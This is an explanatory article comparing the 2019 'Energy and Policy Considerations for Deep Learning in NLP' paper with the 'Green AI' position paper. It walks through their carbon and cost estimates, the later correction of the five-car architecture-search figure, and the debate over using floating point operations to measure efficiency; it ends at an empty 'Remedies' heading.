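# Green AI and the 2019 energy paper by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum

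## What were the two papers, and why did they appear within weeks of each other?

Green AI is artificial intelligence research that considers how much computation it uses and treats efficiency as a measure of quality alongside accuracy. The name comes from a position paper that four researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a laboratory in Seattle, posted online on July 22, 2019. On June 5, three researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had posted estimates of the electricity use, carbon emissions and financial cost of training language-processing models. Later writers usually cite the two papers together.

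The June paper, "the energy paper" for short, is *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell (then a doctoral student), Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum. They argued that the newest models for natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) owe their accuracy to computing that is expensive and emits a lot of carbon, and that developing a model costs far more than training it once. They asked researchers to report training times and how sensitive their models are to settings, called for fair access to computers for academics, and urged the field to prioritize efficient hardware and algorithms.

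Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, argued that the field rewards accuracy and ignores the computing needed to achieve it. They proposed judging research by efficiency as well, and publishing a "price tag" for the computing behind each result, so that an "inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could still write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Citations often name only Roy Schwartz, who is listed first, but he and Jesse Dodge contributed equally, according to a note on the first page. The other authors are Noah A. Smith, who also worked at the University of Washington, and Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive. Dodge was also at Carnegie Mellon University. By March 2021, when both first authors appeared on Changelog's podcast episode *Green AI* (2021), Schwartz had moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

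### From training runs to carbon

These models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer repeatedly processes examples, measures the model's error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs, as a translation service does whenever someone pastes in a sentence.

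Researchers rarely train a model only once. To choose its hyperparameters, settings such as how much each training step can change the model, they usually train it many times with different settings and keep the best. Schwartz and colleagues mention a DeepMind team that tried 1,500 combinations for one language model design. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design itself. A program proposes candidate networks, trains them, and uses their scores to propose better ones. Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one such search. Most of this training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, or on tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google built for neural networks.

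Three multiplications convert a chip's power draw into an estimate of its carbon emissions. Suppose one GPU draws 250 watts for 1,000 hours. It uses 250 kilowatt-hours, where one kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. The building also needs electricity, mainly for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for this by dividing the data center's total energy by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.58, the 2018 world average that Strubell and colleagues adopted, the 250 kilowatt-hours become 395. The last factor is carbon intensity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local electricity supply. Emissions are measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) lists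 carbon intensities of 20 grams for Quebec and 736.6 for a site in Iowa, so the same job emits about 8 kilograms in Quebec and about 291 in Iowa.

### What both groups were reacting to

In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had followed Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. OpenAI's chart runs from AlexNet, an image classifier that trained on two GPUs for less than a week, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Better chips explain part of the rise, but OpenAI gave more weight to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

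OpenAI aimed to be right only within a factor of two or three, a small error next to a 300,000-fold increase. A more important limit is that the figure tracks record-setting runs. OpenAI also listed influential results that had needed very little computing, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most later language models. Schwartz and colleagues use the figure more loosely. Their abstract applies it to the computations "required for deep learning research", though most such research never required computing on that scale. OpenAI took the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, while Schwartz and colleagues were concerned about its cost. The growth has since continued at a somewhat slower rate. Epoch AI, in figures updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020.

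Strubell and colleagues made their case without OpenAI's chart. They worked in NLP, where the increase in compute from one model to the next was easy to see.

| Model | Released | Chips used for training | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | February 2018 | 3 GPUs | 14 | 42 |
| BERT-large | October 2018 | 64 TPU chips | 4 | 256 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 32 TPU chips | 7 | 224 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 512 TPU chips | 2.5 | 1,280 |

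The chips differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide. The amount of training text grew along with the hardware: BERT-large trained on 3 billion word-pieces and XLNet on 32 billion. XLNet came out between the energy paper and the Green AI paper, in time for Schwartz and colleagues to add it to their list. Their own institute had recently released Grover, a text generator whose training took two weeks on 256 TPU chips and cost an estimated $25,000.

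Leaderboards, public tables that rank systems on a shared test, created the incentive for all this. They typically reported accuracy but not the resources used to achieve it, so a team could climb by using more. Boyle (2019) pointed out in *AI researchers want to make it easier to be green* that the Allen Institute's own leaderboards also left out this information.

Both groups worried about money as much as about carbon. Strubell told MIT Technology Review (2019) that training huge models on huge amounts of data was "not feasible for academics", especially graduate students. Schwartz and colleagues raised the same concern about researchers from emerging economies.

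### June to October 2019

MIT Technology Review ran its story on June 6, one day after the energy paper went online. It highlighted the comparison people remembered, between emissions of more than 626,000 pounds of CO2e and the lifetime emissions of an average American car, which are nearly five times lower even with manufacture included. As the article explained further down, the figure was for a single neural architecture search. Ordinary training runs emitted hundreds or thousands of times less. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019), in the June 15 issue, was less careful and attributed the number to "training a single AI". Vice's *Yes, AI Has a Carbon Footprint* led with a more typical result, that training one off-the-shelf model emits about as much as a flight across the United States, and then gave the car comparison.

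Coverage of the Green AI paper began within three days of its posting and included the five-car comparison from June. VentureBeat put the comparison in the opening paragraph of its July 25 story, before mentioning the new proposal. A day later, Boyle quoted Etzioni in GeekWire on the "stunning escalation" in the resources that go into AI models. On July 31, Synced's *Greening AI* presented the paper as an answer to the press stories about carbon footprints.

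Synced's version is plausible but probably incomplete. Schwartz and colleagues call the energy paper "important" on their first page, and seven weeks is long enough to write a position paper. Schwartz told Glaser, a reporter for Slate, in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Think Without Polluting*, that the Amherst result had been "kind of mind-blowing to a lot of people in the community" (but misremembered it as five years of driving one car). In the same interview, however, Schwartz described noticing a troubling growth in energy use, and three of the four Green AI authors were working that summer on a separate, technical study of how computing budgets distort published results. Most likely, both groups were watching the same models grow, and the attention the first paper drew made it a good time for the second.

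*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* was formally published after the early headlines, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose annual meeting opened in Florence at the end of July. Press coverage continued over the summer. The Allen Institute for AI's *News Articles* page lists nine pieces between July 25 and October 29, including a second one from MIT Technology Review, on August 2, urging researchers to stop hiding the climate toll of their work.

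On September 26, the New York Times covered both papers in an article that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted. The article was mainly about the concentration of AI research in a few rich companies, and carbon emissions were a secondary concern. Etzioni told the newspaper that society suffers if only "a handful of places" can work at the cutting edge. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, agreed that accuracy was only one dimension worth measuring and added two others, the amount of data and the amount of skilled human effort.

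### Two tools for reporting

The technical study, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), came out in September. It argued for reporting computing budgets because nobody can tell which model is better without them, a reason unrelated to the climate.

Researchers normally train a model under many settings, choose the version that scores best on validation data (examples held back for such choices), and publish one score from a separate test set. Dodge and colleagues proposed publishing a curve as well, which shows the best validation score to expect after one trial, two trials, and so on up to the number the researchers ran. If they picked their settings at random, the trials they have already run are enough to calculate it. Let P(V ≤ v) be the share of trials that scored v or lower. The chance that n trials all do so is that share to the power n. Subtracting the same expression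 for scores strictly below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v, and the expected best score follows:

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

Dodge and colleagues tried it on a standard test of sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, with 50 random trials each for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression did better with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did better with more. On another sentiment task, the best method also depended on the amount of computing. With under two hours, an older way of representing words that needs less computing than ELMo did best. Between about six hours and a day, ELMo with its parameters frozen was preferable, and at ten days it was better to retrain ELMo on the task. Reporting only the best result leaves out how the ranking changes with the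 amount of computing. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading 2018 NLP conference and found none that reported everything they recommended.

Their formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), which also derived an unbiased replacement. Suppose three trials scored 70, 75 and 80. For a budget of two trials, the formula gives an expected best score of 77.2, but the best scores of the three possible pairs average 78.3. The formula's figure is lower because it in effect allows the same trial to be drawn twice. The bias is slight when the budget is far below the number of trials run and grows toward the right-hand end of the curve, so it should have little effect on the crossover at 10 trials out of 50.

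In October, Lacoste and colleagues, a group in Montreal, followed with the Machine Learning Emissions Calculator, a website that estimates a training job's emissions in CO2e from the type of hardware, the hours of training, and the cloud provider and region. Strubell and colleagues had used a single American average for carbon intensity. Lacoste and colleagues estimated that the choice of data center alone can change a model's direct emissions by a factor of 40, from 20 to 820 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Schwartz and colleagues had considered this dependence on location a drawback of using carbon to compare research, but it is useful to someone deciding where to run a job.

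Lacoste and colleagues acknowledged that the calculator's estimates were rough. It counted only training, and because providers seldom disclose where their electricity comes from, it assumed that each data center drew on its local grid. Its data table gives 566.3 grams for Google's site at Council Bluffs and 736.6 for Microsoft's at Des Moines, both in Iowa. The factor of 40 would also shrink if everyone moved their jobs to the clean data centers, because those would fill up and the remaining jobs would run elsewhere.

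Lacoste and colleagues cited both earlier papers and took up the proposal to judge research partly on efficiency. They also said that the large models in such studies, trained on grids that burn fossil fuels, "are not necessarily representative of common practice". Sasha Luccioni, who helped create the calculator, said in an interview for The Outline's *How to train artificial intelligence that won't destroy the environment* that the Amherst study was a useful way into the subject but something of an edge case, since very few people train such models from scratch.

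## How did the energy paper reach its figures, and which of them hold?

Strubell and colleagues did not repeat the full training runs they studied, some of which had occupied 64 GPUs for days. They ran each model's public code for at most a day, mostly on a single NVIDIA graphics card, and sampled how much power the card, the main processor and the memory drew. For the length of the full run and the number of chips, they relied on published reports. Two formulas did the rest:

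energy in kWh = 1.58 × hours × (processor watts + memory watts + number of GPUs × watts per GPU) ÷ 1,000

CO2e in pounds = 0.954 × energy in kWh

The 1.58 is the PUE, and the 0.954 is the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's average for American electricity, equal to 433 grams per kilowatt-hour.

The large version of the Transformer, for example, is a translation model with 213 million parameters. Its developers had trained it for 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs, and Strubell and colleagues put the power of that setup at 1,515 watts. Over 84 hours that comes to 127 kWh, or 201 kWh with the overheads. At 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh, that gives 192 pounds (87 kilograms).

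| Job | Chips | Hours | kWh | CO2e (pounds) | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 8 P100 GPUs | 12 | 27 | 26 | $41–$140 |
| Transformer, large | 8 P100 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289–$981 |
| ELMo | 3 P100 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 262 | $433–$1,472 |
| BERT-base | 64 V100 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751–$12,571 |
| Architecture search | 8 P100 GPUs | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973–$3,201,722 |
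| Architecture search | 1 TPU | 32,623 | blank | blank | $44,055–$146,848 |

The TPU cells are blank because there was no public information on how much power those chips drew.

### Ordinary training runs

The figures for single runs are roughly right, and if anything a little low. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, measured the large Transformer on the same type of GPU and got 316 kWh, 57% more than the energy paper's 201. They measured 296 watts per GPU, compared with Strubell and colleagues' 189. The Patterson team's reading included fans, power supplies and a network switch, and they suspected that NVIDIA's measuring tool sampled too rarely. Another likely reason for the difference is that Strubell and colleagues took their readings on a different card, the Titan X. BERT's figure is probably low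 too, because it assumes 188 watts for each V100, a chip that averaged 325 watts in the measurements Patterson and colleagues collected.

The PUE of 1.58 errs in the other direction, at least for cloud computing, where many companies reported averages below 1.2. In a short update for the AAAI conference, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2020) kept 1.58 on the grounds that specialized hardware such as GPUs gives off up to 66% more heat than ordinary servers. This was a sensible guess, but the Microsoft data center where OpenAI trained GPT-3 on GPUs that year had a PUE of 1.10. For cloud jobs, the two errors almost cancel. Google calculated that the large Transformer would use 221 kWh on those GPUs in its Iowa data center, 10% above the original estimate.

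The update also halved the carbon factor, to 0.477 pounds per kWh, because Amazon's cloud service now reported getting 50% of its energy from renewable sources. This halved every emissions figure, lowering the large Transformer to 96 pounds and the architecture search to 313,078. Halving goes slightly too far, since the American average already includes 17% renewable electricity. A supply that was half renewable, with the other half coming from non-renewable sources in the usual American proportions, would emit about 0.57 pounds per kWh.

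None of these adjustments makes the emissions from an ordinary training run alarming. Even Google's higher figure for training the large Transformer in an average American data center is 136 kilograms, about a ninth of one passenger's share of the emissions from a round-trip flight between San Francisco and New York.

### Six months of one project

Strubell and colleagues had better evidence, from their own logs, for the claim that developing a model costs far more than training it once. In 2018 Strubell and four coauthors had published LISA (Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention), which won a best-paper award at a leading NLP conference. The model labels parts of speech, works out the grammar of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. Training the final version took 120 GPU-hours and about $5 of electricity.

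Developing the pipeline took 172 days and 4,789 training jobs, including 123 small searches for good hyperparameters. Some jobs crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Together they used 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to running about 60 GPUs continuously for the whole period. Renting that much computing would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000, but the electricity cost only $9,870. At the 12 cents per kWh that Strubell and colleagues assumed, that is 82,250 kWh, and multiplying by the carbon factor gives the 78,468 pounds (35.6 metric tons) of emissions in their paper. A single training run of the same pipeline emitted 39 pounds, about 1/2,000 as much.

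The job count and the GPU time are records, so only the PUE and the carbon factor are uncertain. The multiple of 2,000 fits an academic project with a small model, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the largest models. A team can train a model thousands of times only if each run takes little computing. Patterson and colleagues point out that developers of large language models, whose runs can take a month, cannot make many full-size attempts and probably explore on smaller tasks. They cite one automated design project in which exploration used about as much computing as the final training.

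### From 979 million steps to five cars

The figure that became famous was for a neural architecture search, and it was neither measured nor taken from a log. Google researchers had used the search to look for an improved Transformer, and So, Le and Liang (2019) published the result in *The Evolved Transformer*. Their program tried 15,000 candidate designs, dropped more than 13,000 of them early, and used 979 million training steps in all.

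To turn steps into hours, Strubell and colleagues used the large Transformer, which needs 84 hours for 300,000 steps:

979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 3,263 full training runs

3,263 × 84 ≈ 274,120 hours on eight GPUs

274,120 × 1,515 watts × 1.58 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 656,347 kWh

656,347 × 0.954 ≈ 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons

An average American car accounts for 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, fuel included, which gives the five cars.

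The mistake is in the second line, because the candidates in the search were smaller than the large Transformer. Patterson and colleagues explained that So's team saved time and money by testing designs on a small proxy task and scaling up only the winners. The proxy used the base Transformer, which needs 2.3 times less computation per step, and each step processed an eighth as much text, so one GPU could do the work of eight. Multiplying the two factors before rounding shows that the estimate is 18.7 times too high. Under the energy paper's own assumptions about GPUs, data centers and electricity, the search would have emitted 15.2 metric tons.

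The search actually ran on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days in a Google data center in Georgia. The TPUs did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of electricity as the GPUs, and the building's PUE of 1.10 cut electricity use by another factor of 1.4. The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 metric tons of CO2 equivalent, 88 times less than the published 284.

Cleaner electricity did not cause the overshoot. The Georgia site's supply emitted 431 grams per kWh that month, practically the same as the American average used in the energy paper. A later article by most of the same team, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), nevertheless lists the use of average carbon intensity among the reasons for the overshoot. The AAAI update moved the total closer to the true figure, but did so by changing the carbon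 intensity, the only factor that had been correct for this search.

Google had an obvious interest in a lower number, and outsiders cannot check its power readings. But the larger part of the correction, the factor of 18.7, can be derived without private data from the proxy settings in the Evolved Transformer paper and published training times. Patterson and colleagues, who include all three of that paper's authors, admit that the details were scattered across several of its subsections.

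The energy paper's own table also contained a warning sign, since the GPU version of the search appears to cost more than 20 times as much as the TPU version. For the TPU row, Strubell and colleagues used the base model's training time, ten hours for 300,000 steps on one TPU, and got 32,623 hours, close to Google's count of 32,633. The two rows therefore describe models of different sizes, which explains the gap in cost. With the right model, renting GPUs at the paper's prices would have cost roughly $50,000 to $172,000, close to the TPU range.

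### A search is not a training run

The 284 metric tons was an estimate for a search for a model design. A company runs such a search once, and others can reuse the design. New Scientist and many others took the figure as the emissions from training a model, which would have been wrong even if the figure had been correct. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the spread of "five cars" to a tweet by one of the energy paper's authors that showed a table with the number in it. Strubell co-wrote the 2025 paper with three others, and it covers the misreading in detail but omits the 88-fold correction.

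The table lists the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", as a variant of the large Transformer "w/ neural architecture search". Someone who saw only the table could easily conclude that training one model emits 626,155 pounds.

Researchers made the same mistake as journalists. According to Patterson and colleagues, some later papers reported that training the Evolved Transformer took more than 2 million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. An article by Neil Thompson and coauthors extrapolated from the faulty estimates to a future model that would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reports that one training run of the Evolved Transformer actually takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms, 120,000 times less than the five cars.

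That last ratio favors Google because the 2.4 kilograms are for a run in Iowa, after subtracting the wind power that Google buys there. Without the subtraction, the run emits 14.3 kilograms and the ratio falls to about 20,000. Patterson's statement that the search emitted about 1,300 times as much as one training run also compares Georgia's ordinary grid with Iowa's after the wind purchases. The search used about 250 times as much electricity as the training run.

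The value of the search depends on who uses the result. Strubell and colleagues noted that it improved the best translation score by only 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard scale, for at least $150,000 of computing. Patterson and colleagues answered that Google saved 48.5 metric tons of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted, by using the Evolved Transformer in a single large chatbot, Meena. Savings add up much more slowly for small models. On the original translation task, the new design saves about 10 kilowatt-hours per training run, so it would take around 750 runs to recover the 7.5 megawatt-hours the search used.

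The misreading continued after it was corrected. When Luccioni and colleagues sampled 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025, 9% still said that training a language model emits as much as five cars. Luccioni has also described people using the five-car figure against researchers who apply AI to climate problems, many of whom work with simple statistical models that run on a laptop.

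### Strubell's reply

Strubell answered Google on Bender and Hanna's podcast, in the episode *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (2023). Strubell said the energy paper had made clear that its emissions estimates were for particular hardware and a particular carbon intensity, and that it had left the TPU cells blank because the information was missing. Google had not disclosed its numbers, then was upset when outsiders tried to estimate them. Strubell had commented on early drafts of the Google paper and asked the team to publish the real figures, which Strubell now cites.

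This is a fair defense of the part of the error that came from hardware and data centers, a factor of about five. It does not cover the factor of 18.7, because Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum never told readers that they were treating every candidate as a full-size model. Strubell did concede on the podcast that the estimate for this search was wrong.

Strubell also objected to the forecast in the 2022 article's title. Patterson and colleagues predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then decline by 2030 if the whole field adopted efficient models, specialized chips, cloud data centers and clean locations. Strubell replied that one mistaken estimate is no evidence for that forecast, and raised the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper, people often do so much more of it that total consumption rises.

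Patterson and colleagues' main evidence about total energy use is weaker than it looks. Machine learning accounted for 10–15% of Google's energy use in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and they took the steady share as a sign that consumption was under control. But Google's total rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so a constant share would mean that machine learning's energy use grew by 26% in a year.

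### Later totals

Developers who publish emissions still mostly use the energy paper's method. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, cites the paper as a precedent and estimates the model's emissions at 70 metric tons. *LLM360 K2* (2025) also cites it as a precedent, and covers a model with 65 billion parameters that trained on 480 GPUs for roughly 100 days. Pretraining, the main phase of training, emitted 166 metric tons. Sudden spikes in the model's error added another 50 tons, which an estimate based only on the successful run would miss.

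Larger companies' totals are much higher. *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024), the reports on two generations of Google's open models, both base their totals on hourly energy readings from the company's data centers. The total rose more than ninefold in the about five months between the two reports. The model card for Meta's Llama 3.1, in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, multiplies 39.3 million GPU-hours by the chips' peak power.

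| Training | Year | CO2e (metric tons) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | 2018 | 3.2 | Google's measurements |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 552 | OpenAI's power readings, average American grid |
| Gemma | 2024 | 131 | Google's data center readings |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 1,248 | Google's data center readings |
| Llama 3.1, three models | 2024 | 11,390 | Chips' peak power, local grid |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 | Outside estimate |

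The Llama total is 40 times the mistaken 284 metric tons, and the largest of the three models accounts for 8,930 tons of it. Meta also reports a second total of zero, which counts its renewable energy purchases against its emissions. Luccioni and colleagues compare these pretraining runs to architecture searches, since companies carry out both rarely and reuse the results. The comparison is reasonable, but the 2019 estimate was for one particular search, and it is still wrong for that search. Training GPT-3 had already produced more than the lifetime emissions of five cars by 2020, in an ordinary run without an architecture search.

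The highest recent figures are outside estimates for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, estimates training emissions of 72,816 metric tons, or nearly 1,300 car lifetimes by the energy paper's measure. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimate is more than twice as high, at about 154,000 metric tons, with electricity use of 310 gigawatt-hours. Leading developers now withhold so many details of training that outsiders must again estimate from partial information, as Strubell and colleagues did in 2019.

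## What did Green AI take from the energy paper, and where did it differ?

Schwartz and colleagues cite the energy paper in four parts of Green AI but repeat none of its figures. In the abstract, they cite it for deep learning's "surprisingly large carbon footprint". In the introduction and the review of related work, they use it to support the claims that the growth of language models harms the environment and that the expense keeps many researchers, especially academics, out of the field. In the conclusion, they cite it when they say that researchers rarely publish every experiment behind a result, and that the few full accounts, such as the logs of Strubell's LISA project, had "surprised the community".

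Google's 88-fold correction of the architecture search estimate therefore barely weakens the Green AI paper. It makes the footprint less surprising, but the arguments about access and reporting do not depend on that search. Schwartz's slides for a later talk, *Green NLP*, separate the issues similarly. They list problems that big models cause for researchers, for companies trying to deploy them and for the world at large, and cite the energy paper only for the last.

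Schwartz and colleagues also extended the energy paper's conclusions from NLP to all of machine learning, arguing that these conclusions follow from long-term trends. Their evidence is OpenAI's chart and examples from computer vision, such as a Facebook image classifier trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. These show that the use of computing had grown in other fields too, but neither group estimated energy use or emissions outside NLP.

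### The equation of Red AI

"Red AI" is the Green AI paper's name for research that uses massive computing power to get better accuracy, in effect "buying" stronger results. Schwartz and colleagues describe the cost of a result, R, with one formula:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the computation needed to run the model on one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Because the three factors multiply, a team that doubles the computation per example, uses five times as much data and runs ten times as many experiments needs 100 times as much computation in total.

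E, the computation needed to process one example, can be large even after training. The best version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needed 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs to play a single game, at a cost of more than $1,000 an hour. When D, the size of the training dataset, is large, some researchers may be unable to afford even to store the data. The June 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, took up 242 terabytes.

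LISA's 4,789 training jobs illustrate both H and how rough the formula is. Development used only about 2,000 times as much computing as the final run, because the average job was much shorter. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that different settings can require different amounts of computing, and that the formula leaves out the number of passes through the training data.

The formula also leaves out inference, the computation done when people use a model. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference makes up 80–90% of machine learning work. Suppose training takes 10% of a model's lifetime energy and inference takes 90%. A new design that doubles the training energy but cuts inference energy by a fifth lowers the total by 8%, yet the formula would count only the increase in training. Schwartz and colleagues note that efficient inference can matter more for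 a commercial product, but they focus on the computation used in research.

Their second argument is that extra computation improves results less and less. Accuracy grows at best with the logarithm of model size, so if a tenfold increase in size adds two points, the next two points require another tenfold increase. ResNeXt, an image classifier, needed almost 35% more arithmetic than its predecessor, ResNet, but was only 0.5 points more accurate on a standard test. Extra data and extra experiments also bring diminishing returns, though the evidence is weaker for experiments.

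Even so, Schwartz and colleagues grant that the spending brings benefits. Accuracy on a fixed test may not measure all of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a year later, could perform new tasks when given a few examples, and Patterson and colleagues note that this may save the energy needed to retrain a smaller model for each task.

To find out what researchers were aiming for, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted each paper's stated main contribution.

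| Conference | Field | Papers targeting accuracy | Papers targeting efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | NLP | 90% | 10% |
| NeurIPS 2018 | Machine learning | 80% | 55% |
| CVPR 2019 | Computer vision | 75% | 20% |

A paper could target both accuracy and efficiency. Green AI reports only in a footnote that 55% of the NeurIPS papers targeted efficiency, noting that many of them contained convergence rates or regret bounds, which are mathematical results about how performance improves with more examples or steps. Treating these results separately is reasonable, since a theorem about convergence may never save any electricity, but the figure is some evidence against the view that the field ignores efficiency.

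The survey's sample is small. Its percentages fit 20 papers per conference, so a single paper shifts a result by five percentage points, and the true share for CVPR could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. This is enough evidence that most papers aimed at accuracy, but not enough to rank the conferences. Schwartz and colleagues also wanted to show how common Red AI was, which the survey cannot do because it recorded what papers aimed for and not how much computing they used. A paper that improved accuracy with a small model on one GPU counted the same as one that used 512 TPU chips.

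### Counting arithmetic instead of carbon

The two papers differ most clearly in what they measure. Strubell and colleagues had expressed the cost of training in kilowatt-hours, pounds of CO2e and dollars. Schwartz and colleagues wanted a number that would stay the same in another laboratory, at another time and on other hardware, and they rejected four candidates:

- Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, which also varies over time.
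- Electricity use depends on the hardware.
- Running time depends on the hardware too, and on whatever else the machine is doing.
- The number of parameters does not depend on hardware, but models use their parameters differently. AlexNet has more of them than ResNet and needs far less arithmetic.

Green AI chose the total number of floating point operations (FPO) as its measure, counting the additions and multiplications needed to produce a result. Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate it. For instance, multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of parameters by a list of 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions for each of 1,000 outputs, or about 2 million operations. Adding up every such step gives the count for one example, and multiplying that by the size of the dataset and the number of experiments gives the total.

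Measurements of the large Transformer by Patterson and colleagues show what this choice keeps out of the comparison.

| | Eight P100 GPUs, average US data center | Eight TPUs, Google's Iowa data center |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point operations | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training time | 3.5 days | 0.81 days |
| Electricity | 316 kWh | 40 kWh |
| CO2e from the local grid | 136 kg | 18.9 kg |
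| CO2e after subtracting clean energy purchases | 136 kg | 3.2 kg |

The model and the arithmetic are identical, but net emissions differ by a factor of 42. Ranking models by carbon would reward a team for having access to Google's chips and wind contracts, so Schwartz and colleagues had good reason not to use it to compare research ideas. But FPO doesn't capture what may be the easiest way to cut emissions, which is to train in a cleaner data center. Some Google researchers moved the training of a large model to one after reading a draft of the Patterson paper, and the move would not have changed the FPO count.

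A more serious objection is that FPO can be a poor guide to energy use even on a single machine. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) ran an image 50,000 times through a range of trained image classifiers and measured the electricity used. Across different designs, FPO explained about 8% of the variation in energy use (R² = 0.083) and almost none of the variation in running time (R² = 0.005). Within one family of designs, VGG, it explained 99.9% of the variation in energy use. Processing the same image repeatedly probably leaves much of a GPU idle, which may exaggerate the mismatch between designs, but the contrast with the VGG result is very large.

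The mismatch arises because chips also spend time and energy fetching numbers from memory, and because some operations have to wait for others. Henderson and colleagues cite a network in which one type of operation made up 3% of the arithmetic but took 83% of the training time. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, give the example of setting most of a model's parameters to zero. In theory this can remove the great majority of operations, but current chips cannot skip the zeros efficiently, so the model speeds up much less. They conclude that no single measure of efficiency is enough. *The Framework Tax* (2023) makes the same criticism of FPO for language models.

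In a milder case, Patterson and colleagues report that the Evolved Transformer needs 36% fewer operations than the large Transformer to reach the same accuracy, but uses only 25% less electricity on TPUs and 16% less on GPUs.

Henderson and colleagues also addressed the hardware problem, by running competing methods on the same machine. They built a leaderboard that ranks game-playing algorithms by measured energy, and left out carbon for much the same reason as Schwartz and colleagues. They calculated that a class of 235 students who each ran an algorithm five times on the video game Pong would save 888 kWh by choosing the more efficient of two standard methods. Measured energy is better for comparing different designs when a shared machine is available. FPO works well for comparing sizes of one design, or results from laboratories that share no hardware.

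### The second version

When Schwartz and colleagues revised their paper in December 2020, they accepted much of this objection. They changed their description of FPO from "strongly correlated" with running time to "often correlated", cited the Henderson study, and said FPO's main limitation is that it misses the energy used for communication between components. They still recommended reporting it. Schwartz was less definite in his talk, where he listed experiments, time, operations, energy and carbon under the open question of what to report, and put a question mark after carbon.

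Green AI also softened its definition of the term between its 2019 and 2020 versions, from research that gets new results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it" to research that gets them "while taking into account the computational cost, encouraging a reduction in resources spent". Under the new definition, a method that gains ten points of accuracy for 5% more computing can qualify, which the old one ruled out. The definition of Red AI changed to match, and now required researchers to disregard the cost as well as use massive computing power.

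The revision is also less demanding in other ways. The original suggested that papers "could be required" to plot accuracy against the amount of computation and training data, while the revision suggests only that they can plot performance against the amount of data. It also adds that a model that takes a lot of computation may be justified if many later projects reuse it. The new definition is more sensible, since few useful advances would have met the old one, but it is also much easier to meet.

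### Remedies

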